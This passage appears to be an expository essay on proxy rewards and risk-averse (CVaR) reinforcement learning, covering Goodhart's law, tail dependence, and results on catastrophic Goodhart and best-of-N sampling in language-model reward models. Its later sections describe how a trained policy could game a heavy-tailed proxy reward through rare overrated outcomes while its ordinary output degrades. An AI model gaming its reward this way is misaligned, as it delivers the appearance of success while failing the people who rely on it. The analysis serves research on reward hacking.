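# Whether a proxy reward and the true objective diverge most in the outcomes that risk-averse objectives emphasize

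## Imperfect rewards, risk-averse objectives and the two tails

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect more. The total reward it collects in one run is the return. The people who build such agents seldom have a formula for what they want, so they reward something they can measure instead, called a proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite an agent that learned a racing videogame from a badly chosen reward and scored highly without finishing the course. Language models have a milder version of this problem. Their developers fit a reward function to the judgements of human annotators, and the result is always somewhat wrong because data are limited and annotators are biased.

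Ordinary training maximises the average return. A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes, which appeals to engineers when rare failures are very harmful. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of software that plans a path to an organ for surgery, where the shortest path may run too close to an artery. A risk-averse agent still learns from a proxy reward, though. Its attention to bad outcomes should limit the damage if the proxy is most wrong about the outcomes that look best, but if the proxy is most wrong about the bad ones, the agent is relying on it where it is least reliable.

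### True return, proxy return and proxy error

Suppose a commuter lets a navigation app choose the route. The app records only the minutes saved compared with the usual drive, and this is the proxy return, U. The commuter cares about how good the drive was overall, including its time, danger, tolls and strain. The true return, V, measures this as the number of saved minutes the commuter would count as equally good. The proxy error, X = U − V, is positive when the app overrates a drive.

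Here are ten mornings on one back road, with invented numbers, in order of the app's score.

| Morning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | −20 | −10 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| V | 1 | −12 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 | −30 |
| X | −21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 45 |

On morning 1 the driver stopped for breakfast and the app logged a twenty-minute delay. This was a false alarm, because the outcome was acceptable but the score was terrible. On morning 2 there was a real traffic jam. On morning 10 the road was icy and empty, and the drive was the fastest of the ten, but it was a missed harm because the car nearly ended up in a ditch.

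The lower tail of a distribution contains its worst outcomes and the upper tail its best, but which outcomes fall in each tail depends on the measure used to rank them. Ranked by U, the worst fifth is mornings 1 and 2, where the error averages −9.5 and the app is too harsh. Ranked by V, the worst fifth is mornings 2 and 10, where the error averages +23.5 and the app is far too kind. A claim that a proxy fails "in the lower tail" is therefore incomplete without the ranking used.

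### The average, VaR and CVaR

The risk-neutral objective is the plain average of the proxy return. For the back road it is 3 minutes saved. (The average of V is 0.)

Value at risk, or VaR, is the quantile at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins. With α = 0.2 and ten outcomes, the worst fraction is two mornings, and VaR is the milder of the two, −10. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over that worst fraction, which here is (−20 − 10)/2 = −15. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) calculate it the same way for any sample, by sorting the outcomes and averaging the worst α of them. They also explain that VaR alone is a poor guide because it doesn't measure how severe the losses beyond the threshold are. If morning 1 changes from −20 to −200, VaR stays at −10, while CVaR falls to −105 and the average of all ten outcomes falls to −15.

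In symbols, for a random return Z, Godbout and Durand write

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha[Z]=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_\beta[Z]\,d\beta .$$

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. For a short list of returns, VaR can depend on which quantile defines it. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the upper quantile instead of the lower one, which gives a VaR of 2, the third-worst score, on the ten mornings. CVaR is −15 with either quantile, because it depends only on the distribution and the level, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*.

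At α = 1, CVaR is the plain average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the single worst outcome. Godbout and Durand describe it in another way that makes the effect of proxy error easier to see. CVaR is the lowest average one can reach by reweighting the outcomes, provided that no outcome's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α and the probabilities still sum to one. At α = 0.2 the factor is five. Each morning starts with a probability of 10%, so the two with the worst scores rise to 50% each and the rest fall to zero.

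CVaR magnifies errors in those two scores by the same factor. The breakfast stop, with its error of −21, lowers the average by 2.1 and CVaR by 10.5. The icy morning, by contrast, has the highest score of the ten, so it has no weight in the CVaR of U. If the app had scored it correctly at −30, CVaR would have been −25 instead of −15.

### Signs and levels

Machine learning and finance use different conventions for CVaR. Below, high returns are good, α is the worst fraction of outcomes, and a risk-averse agent maximises CVaR. Finance usually counts losses as positive and gives the level as 1 − α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, minimise the CVaR of losses and list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels, which correspond to an α of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Under their convention, the back road has a CVaR of 15 minutes lost at level 0.8.

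Banks and their regulators mostly call CVaR expected shortfall, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that the two are the same quantity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, requires it at the 97.5th percentile, meaning the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

Conventions for CVaR vary within reinforcement learning too. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to costs, so the bad tail is the upper one. In one formula the level is the worst fraction of outcomes, and in the next it is one minus that fraction.

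### Goodhart's law and the weight of tails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version, from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang (2021), in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, applies the saying to risk measures, arguing that a measure stops being a good gauge of risk once banks manage their portfolios to it.

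In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) refined this taxonomy. Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and adversarial Goodhart happens when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. The regressional and extremal kinds matter most here because selection on the proxy alone is enough to produce them.

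*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the proxy equals the goal plus a normally distributed error, and a chooser keeps every option that scores above some threshold. Options clear the threshold partly on merit and partly on lucky error, so their true return falls predictably short of their score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat. The two are compatible. Because the shortfall is predictable, a chooser who knows roughly how noisy the proxy is can discount the scores accordingly, although the noise itself remains. (*Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 essay by Gregory Lewis, makes the related point that the highest scorers on a predictor are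 seldom the very best on what it predicts.)

In *extremal Goodhart*, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values of the proxy, where the world may differ from the ordinary cases in which people checked the proxy against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough in the familiar range, like a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms happened to be small. Or the process itself may differ beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

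Both models select for high scores, but the same mechanisms apply to low ones. Selecting the lowest scores also selects for errors that lower the score, and extreme values can be low as well as high. Morning 1, for example, is at the bottom of the app's list because of its error.

How much damage selection does depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues define this formally as $e^{tx}P(X>x)\to\infty$ as x grows, for every t > 0. Otherwise the tail is light. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², errors above 20 are a quarter as common as errors above 10. If it is e^(−x), they are about 1/22,000 as common. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it, so heavy tails produce single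 enormous errors. X has a heavy lower tail if −X has a heavy upper tail. No finite set of outcomes can strictly have a heavy tail, because its values are bounded, so Kwa and colleagues use the term for errors that grow large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range they cover. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

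The tails of X are easy to confuse with the tails of U and V. The icy morning has the highest value of X, and it is the best morning by U but the worst by V. We can't tell where in the range of outcomes a proxy's errors lie just from knowing that a few of them are huge and positive.

### The outcomes of one policy and the choice between policies

The example so far covers one road over ten mornings. A policy's outcomes vary in this way because the world is uncertain, and CVaR averages the lower tail of that spread. But the app also has to choose a road, and the scores of the available options form a second spread. Any maximiser, cautious or not, chooses from the upper end of this second spread.

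Suppose there are two more roads. The town route saves one minute on five mornings and two minutes on the other five, for an average of 1.5 and a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.2. The motorway saves 12 minutes on eight mornings and loses 30 on the other two, for an average of 3.6 and a CVaR of −30. A risk-neutral app compares the averages of 1.5, 3 and 3.6 and picks the motorway. An app that maximises CVaR scores each road by its worst mornings, but it still picks the road with the highest score, so it compares 1, −15 and −30 and picks the town route.

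Training a cautious agent works the same way, but in small steps. In each round of the standard method, as Luo and Delage describe it, the algorithm runs the current policy N times, keeps the αN runs with the worst returns, and adjusts the policy to raise the average return in that lower tail. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, the update uses five runs and discards the other 95. The agent therefore learns nothing from the runs that went well, which researchers call "blindness to success".

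The choice is probably harmless with three roads, but with a million, the agent picks the road whose worst scores look best, and they may look good because the bad mornings really are mild or because the app overrates them. Whether a wrong proxy harms a CVaR maximiser more or less than a risk-neutral one therefore depends on the errors in each policy's lower tail and on how hard the agent selects among policies by their lower-tail scores.

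There are three positions on what this means for risk aversion. The first is that the error is worst at the top, because searching for ever higher scores leads to the outcomes that the proxy overrates most, so an objective that ignores the upper tail does less harm. The second is that the error is worst at the bottom, because disasters are rare and the evidence about them is thin. Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda (2013), in *Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization*, trace this weakness to estimates that rest on a small portion of the sampled scenarios. The third is that selection creates the error in whichever tail the agent optimises. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, found that choosing portfolios for their low estimated CVaR made the existing underestimate of risk worse.

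## Why a proxy and its target part at both extremes

The simplest statistical account of proxy error applies equally to both tails. Gregory Lewis gives it in *Why the tails come apart*, which begins with examples of good predictors that track outcomes less closely at the extremes. Tennis players with faster serves tend to be more successful, but the players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best of their time. The highest earners tend to be very clever, but their income is much further above average than their intelligence.

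A proxy and its target may part at the extremes because too much of a good thing does harm. Great height, for instance, might make a basketball player less agile. Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs like this are common, but the pattern is so widespread (the tallest people aren't the heaviest, and the fastest runners aren't the best footballers) that trade-offs are unlikely to explain every case.

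### The ellipse

Lewis's own explanation doesn't depend on a trade-off. If the predictor and the outcome correlate, a chart of many cases, with the predictor on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, forms a tilted ellipse. The stronger the correlation, the narrower the ellipse. Its upper right end is rounded, so the case with the highest predictor value is a little below the case with the highest outcome, which is a little further left.

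A toy model shows why the bulge appears. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Ten people are four standard deviations (SDs) above the mean in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. (About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two SDs of the mean.) Probably none of the ten is also two SDs above the mean in conscientiousness, but about eleven of the 500 should be. Those eleven have a total of at least 3 + 2 = 5, while a typical member of the cleverest group has 4 + 0 = 4. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group.

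A group that scores much lower on the predictor can still have equally good top performers if it is large enough. One of the essay's readers compared the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest young Americans with the ten best among the next 100,000, and estimated that the two teams would be about equally good.

The predictor is still useful. The average member of the cleverest group is richer than the average member of the group below, and Lewis would still bet on a player of 6′11″ against one of 6′4″. In this model, picking the highest score is still the best policy for someone who knows nothing else, but the choice turns out less well than they would expect if they took the score at face value. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart.

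The ellipse looks the same upside down, so the argument applies equally at the bottom. Another reader pointed out that the shortest people are unlikely to also be the least agile, so they aren't as bad at basketball as their height alone would suggest.

### The normal case in numbers

Let U and V be normal, each with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Among outcomes with a score of u, the true return averages ρu, so the average error is

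$$E[X\mid U=u]=u-\rho u=(1-\rho)u .$$

The average gap between the proxy score u and the true return V is (1 − ρ)|u|, so it grows in proportion to the score's distance from the mean and is the same size at both ends. If ρ is 0.9, the average true return is +2.7 for outcomes with a score of +3 and −2.7 for those with a score of −3. On average, the proxy overstates the true return by 0.3 at the high score and understates it by 0.3 at the low score. V varies around these averages with an SD of √(1 − ρ²), about 0.44, whatever the score.

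Ranking the outcomes by V reverses the signs of the average errors. Outcomes with a true return of −3 have an average proxy score of −2.7, so the proxy overrates the truly bad ones on average. The commuter's back road showed the same reversal.

(Lewis's own figures contain a slip. The essay says that with an R-square of 0.5, a case at +4 SD on the predictor should be at about +2 SD on the outcome. As a reader pointed out, the multiplier is R, the correlation itself, and not its square. An R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, which puts the expected outcome at about +2.8 SD.)

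A weak correlation among extreme cases is poor evidence that a proxy is worse there than elsewhere. Correlation falls within any narrow slice of scores, because slicing removes most of the variation in U and leaves the noise as it was. Here it falls from 0.9 overall to about 0.61 among the worst 5% of outcomes by U, and to about 0.07 among the middle 5%. One of Lewis's readers suggested checking this by covering parts of the chart with sheets of paper.

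### What could make one end worse

The errors at the two ends are equal because the ellipse looks the same after half a turn. The error can be larger at one end only if something breaks this symmetry.

Heavy tails that are equally heavy on both sides do not by themselves make a predictor and its outcome diverge at the extremes. A reader of the essay simulated a predictor with very heavy tails on both sides and added normal noise to get the outcome. The most extreme predictor values matched the most extreme outcomes very well, because the noise was tiny by comparison. So the two need not diverge at the extremes when the predictor has heavy tails and the error has light ones. An error with a heavier tail on one side would break the symmetry, and such an error matters most when an agent selects strongly on the proxy.

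A curved relation between the proxy score and the true return would also make them diverge at the extremes. Suppose the average true return at score u is 0.9u − 0.05u². At a score of +3, the average true return is 2.25, so the proxy is 0.75 too high. At −3, it is −3.15, so the proxy is only 0.15 too high. This curve is an example of the hidden trade-off that Lewis considered and set aside as a general explanation. It is also an example of the first form of extremal Goodhart, in which a simple approximation fails outside the familiar range. If the relation curved the other way, the larger error would be at the bottom, where the proxy would be too low.

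Finally, U and V might go together more closely at one end than at the other. Statisticians measure this with tail dependence, which Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, trace to work by Sibuya in 1960. Take the worst 1% of outcomes by U and find the share that is also in the worst 1% by V. Then do the same with the worst 0.1%, the worst 0.01% and so on. The limit of that share is the coefficient of lower tail dependence, and the best outcomes give the upper one in the same way:

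$$\lambda_{\text{low}}=\lim_{q\to 0}P\big(V\le F_V^{-1}(q)\,\big|\,U\le F_U^{-1}(q)\big),\qquad \lambda_{\text{up}}=\lim_{q\to 1}P\big(V> F_V^{-1}(q)\,\big|\,U> F_U^{-1}(q)\big).$$

Here F⁻¹(q) is the quantile with a fraction q of outcomes below it. A coefficient of 1 means the two rankings agree completely in the limit, while 0 means that, far enough into the tail, a terrible score is almost no evidence of whether the true return is equally extreme.

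For a normal pair, both tail dependence coefficients are zero unless the correlation ρ is exactly 1 (Ruppert 2011, *Copulas*). The overlap between the proxy's worst outcomes and the target's therefore shrinks to zero further into the tail, but very slowly. With ρ = 0.9, the two rankings share 64% of their worst 5% of outcomes, 54% of their worst 1%, 44% of their worst 0.1% and about 26% of their worst one in a million. Agents aren't trained on the worst one in a million outcomes, so a coefficient of zero is not by itself much cause for concern.

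### Copulas that favour one tail

A copula describes how two quantities depend on each other, separately from how each varies on its own. Ruppert explains that a copula can be combined with any distributions for the two quantities, and that stretching either quantity's scale doesn't change the copula as long as the outcomes stay in the same order. Copulas are therefore convenient for building proxies that fail at only one end.

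Two standard families, the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, each have tail dependence at only one extreme. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) lists a lower tail-dependence coefficient of 2^(−1/θ) and an upper one of 0 for the Clayton copula, where the parameter θ sets the strength of the link. For the Gumbel copula, the lower coefficient is 0 and the upper one is 2 − 2^(1/θ).

The table below compares both, at θ = 2, with a normal pair. In all three, the proxy and the true return rank two randomly chosen outcomes in the same order three times in four (a Kendall's tau of 0.5). Each entry is the share of the proxy's worst or best outcomes that are equally extreme by true return.

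| Copula | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Limit at the bottom | Best 5% | Best 1% | Limit at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ρ = 0.71 | 40% | 27% | 0 | 40% | 27% | 0 |
| Clayton, θ = 2 | 71% | 71% | 0.71 | 14% | 3% | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ = 2 | 29% | 15% | 0 | 60% | 59% | 0.59 |

A Clayton proxy identifies disasters well but barely distinguishes excellent outcomes from good ones, and a Gumbel proxy does the reverse. All three proxies rank random pairs correctly equally often, so overall accuracy doesn't show which tail is worse. A cautious agent would still get much better information from the Clayton proxy.

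Financial markets are the usual example of stronger dependence at the bottom. One of Lewis's readers offered them as an exception to the argument, because different sectors move largely independently in ordinary times but fall together in a crisis. Lewis wondered whether the sectors are always correlated and a crash only reveals more of the range. Another reader suggested that sectors fall together because most connections between lenders and borrowers pass through a tightly linked financial sector. This second explanation seems better, since two jointly normal variables with a constant correlation show no lower tail dependence, however wide the range.

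Investors dislike this kind of dependence because, as Ruppert notes, several of their assets can suffer extreme losses at once. It is useful in a proxy, because the agent gets a warning if the score collapses whenever the true return does. A traffic jam on the commuter's road provides that warning, since it slows the car and also makes for a bad drive. Ice on an empty road doesn't, since the car can go fast until it slides into a ditch.

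### The difficulty of measuring tail dependence

A researcher who fits an elliptical copula to all the data on U and V will find equal dependence in the two tails, whether or not it is there. Frahm and colleagues point out that every elliptical copula has equal tail-dependence coefficients, and they urge care with this assumption for asset returns because investors react differently to good and bad news. Elliptical copulas include the normal copula and the copula of Student's t, a relative of the normal distribution with heavier tails. With ρ = 0.9 and four degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails), Ruppert's formula gives the t copula a coefficient of 0.63 in both tails, against 0 for a normal pair with the same correlation.

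Frahm and colleagues suggest fitting the two tails separately instead. This is better, but it leaves little data, since only ten of 1,000 outcomes are in the worst 1%. *Tail dependence coefficients*, a page in the documentation for the OpenTURNS statistics library, advises against very low thresholds for this reason. A less extreme threshold provides more data, but Frahm and colleagues show that it also biases the estimate, because the coefficient describes a limit and the added data come from less extreme outcomes. For a proxy, someone must also determine V for each of those outcomes, and measuring V was usually impractical in the first place.

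### Wrong outcomes, right CVaR

Tail dependence measures how often the outcomes a proxy scores worst are also the worst under the true objective. CVaR is an average over the worst outcomes, so a proxy's CVaR can match the true objective's even when different outcomes are worst under each.

For example, in the normal pair with ρ = 0.9, U and V have the same distribution, so each has a CVaR of −2.06 at α = 5%. But V averages 0.9 × −2.06 = −1.86 on the outcomes that the proxy ranks in its worst 5%, and about 36% of those outcomes aren't in the true worst 5%. The proxy scores those misplaced outcomes too low and scores the truly bad outcomes they displace too high, but its CVaR doesn't reveal these errors.

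Two variables with the same distribution have the same CVaR, whatever their copula. For example, the proxy U = −V ranks every outcome backwards. If V is standard normal, so is U, and both have a CVaR of −2.06, but V averages +2.06 on the outcomes that U ranks worst. A proxy can also rank every outcome correctly and have the wrong CVaR. If it doubles every loss and leaves every gain unchanged, it has perfect tail dependence at both ends, but its CVaR is −4.13, twice the true value.

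How much each failure matters depends on how the CVaR is used. A risk manager who reports on one fixed policy needs an accurate value. A developer who trains a policy to improve on its worst-scoring runs needs the proxy to identify the runs that are actually bad, because otherwise the training targets false alarms. The proxy's CVaR can match the true one even when the proxy picks the wrong runs, so a developer who finds a match still knows very little about whether cautious training would help.

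### Bounds on the error in CVaR

The two kinds of disagreement are still related. CVaR is the lowest average obtainable from any fraction α of the outcomes, and we can use this to bound how far a proxy's CVaR can be from the true objective's CVaR.

CVaR(U) is the average of U over the outcomes that are worst by U. The average of V over the same outcomes can't be below CVaR(V), because CVaR(V) is the lowest average of V over any set of outcomes with the same total probability. So CVaR(U) − CVaR(V) is at least the average of X = U − V over the outcomes that are worst by U.

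Now take the outcomes that are worst by V. The average of V over them is CVaR(V), and the average of U over them can't be below CVaR(U). So CVaR(U) − CVaR(V) is at most the average of X over the outcomes that are worst by V. Together,

$$E[X\mid \text{worst } \alpha \text{ by } U]\;\le\;\text{CVaR}_\alpha(U)-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(V)\;\le\;E[X\mid \text{worst } \alpha \text{ by } V].$$

For the normal pair with ρ = 0.9, the limits are −0.21 and +0.21, and the actual difference is 0. On the back road at α = 0.2, CVaR is −15 for U and −21 for V. The difference of 6 lies between the average errors on the two sets of mornings, −9.5 and 23.5.

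Large errors can therefore be harmless to CVaR. If an outcome is in neither the proxy's lower tail nor the true objective's, overrating it doesn't change the limits, however large the error. An overestimate at the top of the proxy's range affects them only if the outcome is truly among the worst, as the icy morning was. False alarms reduce the lower limit, and missed harms raise the upper limit.

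The limits are also closer together when the proxy picks out the right outcomes. An outcome in both tails has the same weight in both averages, so it adds nothing to the distance between the limits. On the back road, only morning 2 is in both tails, so the distance of 33 comes entirely from the breakfast stop and the icy morning. If the two rankings select the same outcomes, the limits are equal, and the error in CVaR is the average error on those outcomes. If no outcome has an error larger than ε, the error in CVaR can't be larger than ε either.

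### Noise and omission

The limits also give the direction of the error in two common cases. In the first, the proxy is the true return plus independent noise that averages zero. The noise also averages zero on the outcomes that are worst by V, so the upper limit is zero and the proxy can't look safer than the truth. Usually it looks riskier. If V is standard normal and the noise is normal with an SD of 0.5, the SD of U is √1.25, or about 1.12, and CVaR at 5% is −2.06 for V and −2.31 for U. The noise exaggerates the upper end by the same amount, with the best 5% averaging +2.06 for true returns and +2.31 for proxy scores.

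If two policies are equally good but the proxy measures one less precisely, a cautious agent that maximises CVaR therefore prefers the one measured more precisely. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, at least when it knows both averages exactly.

The direction reverses if the proxy leaves something out. In Lewis's toy model, intelligence is a proxy for wealth that omits conscientiousness, which is independent of intelligence. The error then averages zero on the outcomes that are worst by U, so the lower limit is zero and the proxy can't look riskier than the true objective. With equal weights, CVaR at 5% is −2.06 for intelligence but −2.92 for the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness. The best 5% of outcomes average +2.92, which is also further from the mean than under the proxy.

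Most proxies probably contain both noise and omissions. The navigation app may log a breakfast stop as a delay, which is noise, and it omits danger, tolls and strain. In the toy model, whatever the proxy omits is equally likely to help or hurt. That assumption fits conscientiousness better than danger, which can ruin a drive but can't make one wonderful. When an omitted factor is mostly harmful, the largest errors shift towards the outcomes that are worst under the true objective.

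## The case that error is worst at the top

The proxies so far have only scored outcomes that would have happened anyway. Training an agent on a proxy changes which outcomes happen, making high-scoring ones more common and low-scoring ones rarer. An outcome that the proxy overrates may occur once in a million ordinary runs and still become a large share of what the trained agent does. The case that proxies fail worst at the top starts from these opposite effects on the two tails. "The top" here means the outcomes that score highest by U, some of which may be terrible by V.

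### A few enormous scores

Developers of language models usually penalise the trained policy for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence. If outcome x has probability Q(x) under the starting policy and P(x) after training, then

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one is zero when the two are identical, and it rises as training makes rare outcomes common. The agent maximises its average proxy return minus β times this divergence, so a smaller β lets it move further from the original policy. The penalty is meant to keep the agent among familiar outcomes, where the proxy is fairly accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the proxy return has a heavy upper tail.

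The proof constructs a policy that gets around the penalty. Suppose the proxy return averages zero under the starting policy. For a target c and a high score t, the new policy raises the total probability of scoring above t to c/t, keeping the proportions among those outcomes the same, and slightly lowers the probability of everything else to compensate. The outcomes above t then add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average, while the other outcomes still average about zero. The average proxy return therefore rises by about c or more, however high t is.

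Almost all of the KL cost comes from the outcomes above t:

$$D_{KL}\approx\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_Q(U>t)} .$$

As t rises, c/t shrinks in proportion, while the logarithm grows because scores above t were rarer to begin with. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product falls to zero. The table gives this product for c = 10, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for a heavy tail, where the starting probability of exceeding t is 1/t², and an exponential tail, where it is e^(−t).

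| Score t | Probability of exceeding t after training | KL cost, tail 1/t² | KL cost, tail e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent gains its 10 points for almost no penalty. In the last row, it behaves as before in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, so someone reading a sample of its output could easily miss the change. With the exponential tail, the penalty stays near 10, and with a normal tail it would grow with t.

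Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V has a light tail, a policy with a very small KL divergence can't have an average V much above the starting policy's. The proxy return can therefore grow without limit while the true return is no better than before training, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The gap between the two returns comes from error at the highest scores.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, the proxy return and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, so V could still improve. They are more pessimistic about a common variant in which developers hold the KL divergence near a target. An agent can then keep raising its score by making its rare overrated outcomes more extreme, and stay within the target by letting its ordinary output get worse. A bounded reward function would prevent this.

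### Selecting for high scores

The same contrast between heavy and light tails appears without a KL penalty. Suppose that an agent draws outcomes at random until one scores at least t, and that the error X is independent of the true return V. Kwa and colleagues show that if X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V of the accepted outcomes returns to the overall average as t rises. The result requires a condition slightly stronger than heaviness, but the usual heavy-tailed distributions meet it. If the tail of X is instead lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted outcomes grows without limit.

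For example, a good outcome with V = 2 needs an error of at least t − 2 to be accepted, while a bad one with V = −2 needs at least t + 2. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the good outcome is 8% more likely to be accepted at t = 100 but only 0.8% more likely at t = 1,000, so a very high score is almost no evidence that an outcome is good. If the chance is e^(−x), the good outcome is 55 times as likely to be accepted at every threshold, and with normal errors its advantage grows as t rises.

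Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. With N = 64, half of the picks come from about the top 1% of answers by score. As N grows, the pick's true return, which has an upper limit in this setting, approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal, levels off above the average if they are Laplace (with exponential tails), and falls back to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

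In simulations with up to 512 samples, the heaviest-tailed errors made the true return rise and then fall. Errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom produced no fall, although the theory predicts one with enough samples. A developer who tests a reward model on a few hundred samples could miss tail errors that more samples would reveal.

A heavy tail in the scores does less harm if it comes from the true return. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared the tails of the goal and the error, also assuming that the two are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, summarise what is known for the four combinations:

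| | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| **Light-tailed V** | V keeps rising, although its correlation with U fades | V stops short of its maximum, and a heavier error tail makes this worse |
| **Heavy-tailed V** | U stays informative and V keeps rising | The result depends on which tail is heavier |

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that more samples can keep helping best-of-N under heavy-tailed rewards if correct answers dominate the tail.

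### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

Llama's texts are the more relevant sample, since developers start training from a competent model. The rewards for these texts were roughly normal with a left skew, so the longer tail was at the bottom. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is, should settle on a value if the tail is heavy, but it never did. The Pythia model's rewards for the random tokens also looked normal. Starling's rewards for the random tokens had a slight right skew and an outlier, and their tail could have been heavy or light.

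Random sampling seldom reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This search therefore didn't find the large reward gains at low KL divergence that the theorem describes.

These are the tails of the reward U, whereas the results on selection concern the tails of the error X. If U is light-tailed, X probably is too, but heavy tails in X and V could cancel. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for extreme values, or check how stable its parameters were.

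However, newer work suggests the same. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of rewards for model-written answers closely follow a truncated normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

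They therefore had to create heavy tails to study them, which they did by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained a model with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model's scores in place of V. The stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy return generally kept climbing. The powers didn't change the order of the responses, so the damage came from the larger gaps between scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order, so it would have picked the same responses as before.

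There is little evidence that today's language reward models have the heavy tails that make catastrophic Goodhart possible. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have them, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

Light-tailed errors should never make optimisation harmful if they are independent of V. But Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising small reward models too hard lowered the true return. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V.

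### Errors that depend on the true return

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy errs only on middling outcomes. V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore exact for the best and worst 16% of outcomes by V, and unbiased for the rest. They state that the average V of outcomes with a proxy score of at least t tends to 0 as t rises, but the limit is 1.

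An outcome outside the middle range can reach a high t only if V itself does, and the probability of that falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). An outcome in the middle needs an error of at least t − V, and because the errors have an SD of 2, this probability falls only as e^(−(t−V)²/8). Nearly all very high scores therefore come from the middle range. Within it, a true return of v has a relative probability of about

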